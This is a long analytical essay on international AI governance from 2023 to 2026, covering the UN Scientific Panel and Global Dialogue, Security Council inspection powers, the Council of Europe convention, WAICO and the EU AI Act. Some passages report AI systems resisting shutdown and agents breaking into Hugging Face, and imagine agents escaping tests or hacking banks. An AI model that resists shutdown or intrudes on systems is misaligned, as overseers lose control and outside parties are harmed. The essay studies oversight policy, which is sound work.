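The G20 has about twenty members, while all 193 United Nations member states can vote in the General Assembly, including the many that the OECD and the early summits left out. Since 2023 the UN has produced an advisory report on AI, a scientific panel and a yearly conference. Its Security Council also has the legal power to order a state to admit inspectors, which no other forum on AI has.

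### The agency that the advisers did not propose

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed 39 people to a High-level Advisory Body on AI and asked them how the world should govern the technology. They came from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups, but served in a personal capacity. Carme Artigas, then a Spanish secretary of state, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, co-chaired the group. The body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024.

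The advisers looked at seven recent AI agreements from outside the UN, including the OECD principles and the Bletchley Declaration. Only seven countries had taken part in all of them, and 118, mostly poorer ones, in none. This helps explain why the recommendations were mainly about inclusion and knowledge. The advisers proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a common data framework and a small AI office inside the UN secretariat. In remarks published by the UN, Guterres backed all seven proposals as a way "to build on existing efforts".

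None of these proposals would let anyone examine a model. The advisers had considered a stronger institution, which its supporters often compare to the IAEA. Their interim report in December 2023 left open the possibility that the world might need binding rules and a body to enforce them. The final report did not recommend an agency at that stage, but suggested that governments might have to consider one, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated.

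There is a good argument for waiting. In 2024 governments did not agree on which risks were serious, so they could not have told inspectors what to look for. A scientific panel could help with that first. A small office could also start work in months, while an agency would need a treaty. The condition about concentration makes sense too, since inspectors can visit a few large laboratories but not every computer that runs a downloaded model. But the report set no measurable threshold for either condition, so a government that opposes an agency can always say it is too early.

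### The Compact and the 2025 resolution

On 22 September 2024, days after the advisers reported, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. Russia and a few allies had tried to add a clause against UN interference in states' domestic affairs. The Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it, then adopted the whole package without a vote. A year later, Guterres called the Compact "the first universal agreement on AI governance" in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*, but it is not legally binding. Governments committed to creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and left the design of both to further talks.

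Costa Rica and Spain led those talks, which took most of a year. In August 2025 the Assembly adopted the resulting resolution by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, said the group had been flexible in the negotiations but still expected help building its members' AI capacity. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, put more weight on the panel's scientific independence.

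The resolution limits both bodies to non-military uses of AI, so a system that helps an army choose targets is outside their remit even if it runs on the same model as a civilian product.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and must publish a yearly assessment of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Panel may not tell governments which policies to adopt, and it cannot demand documents from a company or test a model that the company wants to keep private. At the yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments and others discuss the Panel's findings and exchange experience. The resolution calls for a non-binding summary from the Dialogue's co-chairs.

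### Forty experts and a recorded vote

More than 2,600 people applied to join the Panel. The UN's technology office, its telecommunications agency (the ITU) and UNESCO reviewed the applications, according to Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*, and Guterres sent the Assembly a list of 40 names. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list.

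The list passed by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Many American allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

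Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links with Russian state institutions and helped manage a state-owned bank. Britain urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. These are modest worries for a group that summarises published research. They would be far more serious if its members could see a company's unreleased models, because a government might then suspect an expert of passing secrets home.

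On 1 July 2026, after about three months' work, the Panel released its first findings in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026). The report covers seven subject areas, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026). Its main warning was that AI is developing faster than scientific understanding or governments' ability to adapt, and could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users" (quoted in UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, 2026). According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, the Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI would remain under human control and reported that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down.

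Saying that there is no guarantee acknowledges what scientists do not know, which is a weaker claim than predicting disaster. Published experiments on shutdown tend to put a model in an artificial situation, so they can show that it sometimes resists but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. Companies have better evidence of how often this happens in their records of internal use, but the Panel has no right to see those records. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Panel's related warning that policymakers need evidence but may not get it until it is too late to act. The Panel plans its first comprehensive report for 2027.

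The Panel can also respond more quickly. In September 2026 it published a short brief on AI agents, which described how, two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Panel could write about that case so soon because the companies involved had disclosed it, and the brief would not have included a similar incident that a developer had kept quiet.

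Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, also co-chairs the UN Panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Governments receive two assessments with overlapping leadership, and both depend largely on what companies and researchers choose to publish. The UN assessment covers more subjects and has a mandate from the whole Assembly, which may make it harder for governments outside the summits to dismiss.

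### The first Global Dialogue

Governments held the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, hoped it would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference that wrote the UN Charter. The meeting produced much less than that. It called for an inclusive and collaborative system of AI governance, and participants wanted to move from abstract ethics to practical measures, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Guterres asked for "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", as quoted by the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika. A second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026).

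Attendance was a more concrete achievement. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion of AI before. His advisers had found about as many countries outside every major agreement.

The preparations also showed that governments' priorities differed from those of other groups. More than 1,500 organisations and individuals sent written submissions. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, data and computing power, while most other groups put safety first. That choice is understandable for a government whose country has no frontier developer and few data centres. Such a government would also lose very little if inspectors could visit frontier laboratories, since its country has none. Many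 states were in a similar position when they joined the NPT, which offered them civilian technology in return for accepting safeguards, but nobody in Geneva had a comparable bargain to offer.

Annalena Baerbock, then president of the Assembly, told an audience in Geneva that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible", Stokel-Walker reports. In the same week, the ITU launched a separate commission on AI with more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. The commission is meant to widen access and build trust, and has no regulatory role.

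### Four briefings to the Security Council

Delegations raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea organised another in September 2025. The meeting on 23 September 2026, called by France and chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, was the first to concentrate on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

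Bengio and three company heads briefed the Council. They were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. All four wanted better reporting of AI incidents, though they stressed different things:

- Bengio asked for a common definition of an incident and a shared mechanism for reporting them. He also wanted international agreements to promote technical methods that make AI safe by design.
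- Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are. He proposed secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn each other of new weaknesses.
- Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also asked for common tests, and for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models.
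- Delangue called for stronger standards on monitoring and disclosing incidents. He considered the unequal distribution of powerful AI the biggest danger and defended openly available models as a remedy, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026).

Amodei's request came closest to inspection, because one state can hardly verify a rival state's model from a company's own statement about it. Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). That rule would be demanding only if someone outside the company judged the evidence.

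The five permanent members did not agree on what should follow. Barrot urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global system of governance. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said governments could not leave public protection to technology companies, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better emergency response and cooperation across borders, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Michael Kratsios, for the United States, told the Council it should be sharing best practices, "not establishing a global regulatory scheme", in a speech quoted in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted humans to stay in control of AI but said each state should decide on its own controls, according to 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026).

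The meeting ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of AI development, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. Nine months earlier, only four of the Council's 15 members had signed a joint statement on AI and security, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. France was the only permanent member among them.

### Guterres's call from Bridgetown

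The UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which had more than 250 participants and closed on 23 November 2026. At the summit, Guterres called on states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*.

The formal call was more cautious. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, it asked member states only to "begin discussions" on a framework. A government could therefore answer the call by attending a meeting in 2027, even if no framework existed by the end of that year.

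According to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, the framework should include common approaches to testing, shared safeguards, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Guterres also wanted countries to report serious incidents across borders. He asked for compatible national approaches rather than one set of rules for the whole world.

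National testing is a realistic aim for Britain or the United States, which have institutes and expert staff, but it is much harder for most other countries. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said high-income countries had about 500 teams able to respond to serious AI incidents and low-income countries had six. A government without such a team would have to rely on a foreign institute or on the developer. Guterres had proposed a global fund to help, with a first target of about $3 billion, but the hosts' closing declaration named no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. The newspaper also found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing.

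"Independent oversight" could mean a committee that reads reports from national regulators or a team with a right to enter a data centre. The Bridgetown organisers did not set out to negotiate a treaty or binding rules, so nothing in the call would yet give anyone that right. Guterres will not lead the talks because he leaves office at the end of December, but he said he would recommend the subject to his successor.

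Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, had a more practical idea for how a small state could get some control. When asked, she agreed that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have an off switch for the company's models, which she would make a condition of sale. Macron argued in a video message that accepting the Paris Call's principles should be a condition of access to markets. Buyers can impose terms like these without waiting for the United States or China to sign anything. But Barbados alone is too small a market to worry a large developer, so many countries would have to insist on the same terms.

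### The vote of 79 to 57

The day after the summit closed, the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes every member state, voted on a Russian draft resolution titled "Supporting the functioning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance". Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and Brazil, China and India were among the states that voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

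The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) relies on a UN press release of 25 November and reports 47 abstentions, while Russian outlets report 42. The full Assembly is due to vote on the draft in December.

The draft has 13 paragraphs. It affirms the UN's central role in discussing AI and calls for respect for human rights from a system's design to its retirement. It also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, supports wider access for developing countries and excludes military uses, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Governments had accepted most of these ideas before. The Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI in March 2024, and 140 countries backed a Chinese one on capacity-building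 that July, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026).

Opponents therefore objected more to procedure than to principles. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. It was probably referring to the review of the Global Digital Compact, due in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Britain said the vote proved that the text lacked consensus. The United States argued that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against it.

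Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, dismissed these arguments as pretexts for delay. His complaint has some merit, since a resolution supporting two existing bodies should not have been hard to accept. But some governments outside the Western group also had doubts. Mexico voted in favour but insisted that the draft must respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue.

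The vote of 79 to 57 showed that the consensus of August 2025 had broken down within fifteen months, even on a text without obligations. The draft did not provide for inspection, so the result does not show which states supported or opposed international oversight. European governments had helped to create the Panel, and some of the governments that voted no, including Canada and Norway, had endorsed the September appeal for mandatory testing and a possible institution to enable verification. Russia had told the Security Council that controls on AI were a national matter.

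### What the Assembly can do without the Council

The UN Charter lets the General Assembly make binding decisions on the organisation's budget and internal affairs, but on most other matters, including AI, it can only make recommendations. Even if all 193 members voted to open their data centres to UN inspectors, a government that later refused them entry would not have broken a legal duty.

The General Assembly can create a team of investigators, but it cannot give them the right to enter a country. In December 2016, after Russian vetoes had blocked the Security Council, the Assembly voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to set up a body to collect evidence of serious crimes in Syria. The staff could not work inside Syria while Bashar al-Assad's government was in power. They worked from Geneva with documents, images and the testimony of people who had left.

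The Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, under a mechanism the General Assembly set up in 1987. His team reached the Damascus suburb of Ghouta within days of a sarin attack in August 2013, but only after the Syrian government agreed to the visit.

The UN could create something similar for AI incidents fairly quickly, and it might be quite useful. If an AI agent from one country damaged a hospital's network in another, the victim's government could invite UN experts to examine the hospital's computers and publish their findings. The experts would still need permission from the developer's home state to see the company's logs, which might be the only way to learn whether its engineers had noticed the problem and let the agent continue.

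### Inspections ordered under Chapter VII

Only the Security Council can overrule a refusal. Article 25 of the Charter obliges every UN member to carry out its decisions. Under Chapter VII, once the Council has determined that there is a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it can take measures such as imposing sanctions or authorising force. The Charter's protection of matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction does not prevent these enforcement measures.

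A decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. A state in a dispute must abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully. That rule does not apply to votes under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto an inspection of its own territory.

The Council imposed its strongest inspection order on Iraq after the Gulf War. Resolution 687 of April 1991 made a ceasefire depend on Iraq giving up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and any nuclear weapons programme. The resolution passed by 12 votes to 1, with 2 abstentions. It gave the nuclear inspections to the IAEA and the rest to a new UN commission. When Iraq obstructed the inspectors, the Council demanded in August that Iraq give them immediate and unrestricted access to any place they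 wished to see.

Iraq had just lost a war, and it could not freely sell its oil until the Council was satisfied. Even so, its officials hid documents and in September 1991 held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days. The inspectors destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons. They left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. Reports soon followed that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, which strengthened the suspicion that UN inspectors could be spies.

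UN weapons inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after a unanimous Security Council vote and carried out more than 700 inspections without finding the weapons stocks that the United States said Iraq was hiding. The United States and its allies invaded anyway in March 2003 and found no such stocks either. The inspectors' findings were broadly right, but the Council had no way to make a permanent member wait for them.

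Without that kind of pressure, a Council order can fail, as it did with North Korea. After the country's first nuclear test in 2006, the Council demanded that it give the IAEA more access than an ordinary safeguards agreement provides. IAEA monitors returned from 2007 to 2009, but under a separate political deal, and North Korea then expelled them.

### Whether the Council could do this for AI

The subject of AI would probably not prevent the Security Council from acting, because the Charter does not define a threat to peace and the Council has used the term broadly. In September 2014 it applied the term to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. An AI agent that disabled power grids in several countries could surely qualify. France already argues that AI belongs on the Council's agenda because it makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

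The veto is a much greater obstacle. All nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026 are based in countries that hold one. Four are in the United States (Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), three in China (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai), one in France (Mistral AI) and one in Britain (Google DeepMind, which is American-owned). The American government rejects global governance of AI, so it would almost certainly veto an order to inspect OpenAI. China could likewise veto an order to inspect DeepSeek.

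In countries without a veto, the Council could in principle order inspections, for example of a data centre in the Gulf or a developer in Canada. But if an American company ran the data centre, or an ally of a permanent member owned it, a veto would again be likely. Inspections would then fall mainly on states with neither a veto nor a powerful ally, while the most capable models went uninspected. Governments that already resent the Council's unequal rules would have good reason to object.

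The Council also usually acts after a crisis has begun. Iraq, for example, had already invaded Kuwait when it faced inspectors. But AI safety inspectors would be most useful before a dangerous model was released or escaped.

The Council could still do two narrower things if its permanent members agreed. First, it could impose a general duty on all states, as it did in Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires governments to prohibit private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. That resolution arguably already covers a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen, and a similar text could oblige states to make developers guard against such use, much as Amodei suggested. States report on Resolution 1540 to a committee, which has no inspectors.

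The other is to give legal force to a deal the great powers have already made. In September 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and the Council then required Syria to give inspectors immediate and unfettered access. If Washington and Beijing ever agreed on inspections for AI, the Council could require other countries to accept them too, but it could not bring about the initial agreement.

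The Assembly can also open a treaty for signature without the Council's approval. It did so in September 1996 with a ban on nuclear tests, which India had blocked in the disarmament conference in Geneva. The Assembly adopted the text, which provides for on-site inspections, by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and the United States and China are among those that have not, so its inspectors have never had the right to enter any site.

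## Binding agreements that still lack inspectors, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, states have signed two AI agreements meant to be legally binding: the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, and the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Neither provides for inspectors, so even universal membership would not give inspectors access to data centres. The nuclear test ban treaty does provide for inspectors, but it has never taken effect. Some governments can compel a company to let outsiders examine its models, but only under domestic law.

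### A convention on AI and human rights

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. On 5 September 2024, in Vilnius, it opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature (Council of Europe, 2024). Several non-members, including the United States, Canada and Japan, had helped to write it.

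The convention mostly addresses how AI can affect individuals, courts and elections. Each party must ensure that the use of AI respects its existing human rights obligations, and must protect equality, privacy and democratic debate. If software recommends that an office refuse someone a welfare benefit, for example, that person should be able to learn enough about the system to contest the decision and complain to an authority.

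Article 16 comes closest to the concerns of Bletchley and Seoul. It requires governments to have measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems. These measures must require testing, "where appropriate", before first use and again after a significant change. Governments must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses they find incompatible with human rights. But the convention sets no capability threshold and specifies no test, so each government decides when testing is appropriate. Throughout the convention, the parties promise to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a party whose laws already cover the subject may not have to change anything.

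On the scales of Abbott and colleagues, this agreement is high in obligation but low in precision and delegation, like the 1985 ozone convention. This agreement's preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so negotiators could later add a more precise protocol, as they did with the ozone convention.

### Companies, security services and laboratories

A government must apply the convention in full to its own authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For all other private activity, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can either apply the convention's principles and duties to companies or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it has chosen, and it can change the declaration at any time.

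The first declarations differ on private companies. Norway will apply the principles and duties to them, and the EU will do the same through its AI Act, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. A shopping centre that uses facial recognition may therefore have different duties from one member country to another, although a police force using the same software has the same duties in all of them.

A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

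The research exemption excludes much of what a frontier laboratory does before releasing a model, though the exception to it may still matter. If an agent escaped from a test and copied a hospital's patient records, the government could hardly call the test ordinary research, because the patients would have lost their privacy. But the convention would then apply because of the kind of accident an inspector would want to prevent.

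### Reports to other governments

The convention legally requires each party to choose one or more bodies to oversee compliance in its own country. These bodies must be independent and have the powers, expertise and money to do the job. A national authority with a right to search offices could satisfy this requirement, but the convention doesn't say which powers are necessary, and it gives no foreign or international official any access.

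Each government must also report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The Conference consists of government representatives, who can exchange information, recommend how to interpret the convention and help settle disputes amicably. Unlike the Paris climate agreement, the convention does not provide for experts to review the national reports. No court has compulsory jurisdiction over disputes under the convention, and a party can leave on three months' notice without giving a reason.

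The convention is not yet in force. It needs the consent of five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states. Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, in the Dutch government's treaty register, shows 20 states and the EU as signatories on 23 October 2026, but only one ratification, the EU's on 15 May. The Council of Europe announced that ratification from a ministerial meeting in Chișinău. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions.

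The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from the Council's member states. The EU's ratification counts only towards the total of five, because the EU is not a member state of the Council. Four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states. A waiting period of at least three months then follows, so the convention cannot take effect before February 2027.

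Even then, it may not bind the countries that matter most for frontier AI. The United States signed on the first day, under President Joe Biden, but ratification looks unlikely under a government that rejects global governance of AI. China took no part in the negotiations and could join only after the convention enters into force and the existing parties unanimously agree to invite it.

### The organisation in Shanghai

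China has built an organisation that is much easier to join, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Malaysia and Serbia also signed.

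Dominica signed on 30 July. Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day, according to a report on the Beijing news site Qianlong. That brought the total to 37 signatories, and by November China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. Georgia is the only one of the first 37 to have also signed the Council of Europe's convention.

*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, repeats a Chinese estimate that the 37 states account for nearly half the world's land and population. Their share of the population is closer to 40 per cent. No EU or G7 member has signed.

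The agreement's text is public, and the law professor Konstantinos Magliveras has examined it article by article. It has four aims:

- to make human-centred AI available to everyone
- to widen international cooperation under fair and non-discriminatory conditions
- to reduce the gap in access between countries
- to address AI's risks collectively

The organisation is to match members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, help them build skills, and coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards. It covers only civilian AI. None of the functions that Magliveras lists involves testing a model, investigating an incident or examining a member's companies, so the organisation has few means of pursuing the fourth aim.

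Magliveras raises the possibility that WAICO could adopt binding principles without a further treaty, and that these might influence the UN's work. This is speculative. The functions he describes are to "align", "coordinate" and "share", and it isn't obvious that they would let WAICO impose a safety rule on a member that voted against it.

### Votes, money and admission

WAICO's Council makes decisions, and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council seeks consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, at least 26 would have to attend, and if all 26 voted, 18 could carry a decision. China has no veto under this rule, which makes the Council more equal on paper than the UN Security Council.

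The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect, so it could start with three members. Under the same rule, two of them would be enough for a meeting, and if one abstained, the other could decide alone.

WAICO's members pay annual contributions on a scale derived from that of the Universal Postal Union, which sorts countries into ten classes, plus an extra one for the least developed. WAICO can also earn income from joint projects, and it can accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. A body with inspectors would need stricter rules, since a developer could otherwise help to pay the people who examined its models.

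Any state can apply to join, and the Council approves applications, but the agreement sets no criteria for membership. An applicant does not have to regulate its developers, report incidents or accept outside tests. The rules allowed Iran to join while it was still keeping nuclear inspectors out of its bombed sites.

The public text of the agreement does not specify the powers of the Council's chair, the rules of procedure or what each member will pay, and leaves these to later decisions by the Council. SESEC noted after the signing that the organisation was still settling its leadership.

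It is also unclear whether WAICO legally exists yet. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The Russian broadcaster Vesti reported on 18 November that Russia's government had accepted it too. Public reports do not confirm a third approval. The Russian business site Klerk.ru says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree and may have confused the two.

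The members have nevertheless begun to meet. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a gathering in Beijing as the organisation's first summit. Iran's delegates asked for affordable access to computing power and models, criticised sanctions and proposed a department for AI ethics. They also warned about military AI, which the agreement does not cover.

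### Beijing's case and the doubts about it

President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). António Guterres, who attended, called it a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023 and said every nation needed a seat at the table. China promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

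Many of the countries that earlier AI agreements left out need trained staff and affordable models more urgently than a framework for frontier risk, and WAICO offers them help as well as a vote. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) quotes an Asian diplomat who told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries who are being left behind".

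China also denies that it is building a closed bloc. In November its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, adds that observers see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for AI and chips.

Observers question who will run the organisation in practice. China proposed it, hosts its headquarters and keeps the official copy of the treaty. Magliveras describes the organisation as a project that one state has so far devised and carried out. SESEC compares it with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and leaves open whether members will simply adopt Chinese-led standards.

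Those standards could spread without a Council vote. If Chinese companies supply most of the models and cloud services that WAICO offers its members, public agencies in those countries will probably train their staff on Chinese systems and write rules to suit those systems. American companies gain influence similarly elsewhere. But this influence would be a problem for an inspectorate, because China, the host country, is also home to DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which inspectors would need to examine.

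Unlike the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, WAICO offers technology without asking for inspections in return. This probably helped it gain 38 signatories in a few months, but it also means China has not used its most attractive offer to obtain any commitment on safety.

### Compulsory access in Europe and Illinois

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office. Under Article 91 the Commission can demand documents and other information from a developer, and it can fine a company that refuses or supplies false or misleading information.

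Article 92 also lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Office can do this to judge compliance when the company's information is not enough, or to investigate serious risks at European level, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Act presumes that a model is capable of creating such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

The Commission can appoint outside experts for the evaluation. It may request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and must give its reasons and a deadline. If a company does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw the model from the market.

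The British and American institutes have no such power. In Europe, a developer that refuses an evaluation breaks the law, regardless of what its model contains. The evaluation power resembles a treaty right of inspection in that respect, although it comes from legislation and covers companies instead of states.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act covers access to models but does not mention visits to laboratories. The Act also excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market. If a company used its most capable model only to speed up its own research, it could argue that the AI Office had no right to examine it. By the time the dispute was resolved, the company might already have a more capable model.

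In the United States, Illinois will require audits from 2028. These will be a legal duty, unlike the audits promised in the White House Accord, so a company cannot drop them by rewriting its safety policy. How much the audits reveal will depend on how freely auditors can examine unreleased models and question staff. Congress could override the duty before it begins, since federal law takes precedence over state law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

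### Where domestic powers stop

A government can make rules for foreign companies that sell in its market, but it cannot send officials to enforce them in another country without that country's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice set out this limit in 1927, in a case about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship. The AI Office can therefore fine an American developer or exclude its model from Europe, but it would need the United States' consent to search the developer's offices in San Francisco.

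A company can also avoid European rules by staying out of the European market. Meta withheld the image-reading versions of its Llama models from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. Leaving altogether would be expensive for a large developer, so the EU has more influence than Illinois or Barbados. But the EU may face American tariffs if it uses that influence. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory against American companies.

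Other governments have no right to request an evaluation by the AI Office or to see everything it finds. Suppose officials in Kenya suspect that criminals are using an American model to empty mobile-money accounts. They could send their evidence to the AI Office, but it would not have to open a case, and if it did, it would have to protect the company's trade secrets. Kenyans would benefit if the company then corrected the model everywhere, but not if it corrected only the version it sells in Europe.

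The five questions from the opening section give different answers for each of these arrangements:

| Question | Council of Europe convention | WAICO agreement | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Illinois audit duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | States that ratify, once it is in force | States that ratify or accept, once it is in force | Developers that supply models in the EU | Developers covered by the state's law |
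| To what? | Protecting rights, largely by measures of their own choice | Contributing money and cooperating | Documenting models, managing serious risks and giving access on demand | Undergoing audits from 2028 |
| Who checks? | National bodies; other governments receive reports | Nobody has the task of checking AI safety | The AI Office and experts it appoints | Auditors |
| Can the checker enter without fresh consent? | No international right | No | Yes, into the model by technical means | The audit is compulsory, but its depth depends on the rules |
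| What follows a breach? | Discussion or negotiation between governments | No specific safety duty to breach | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal from the market | Enforcement by the state |

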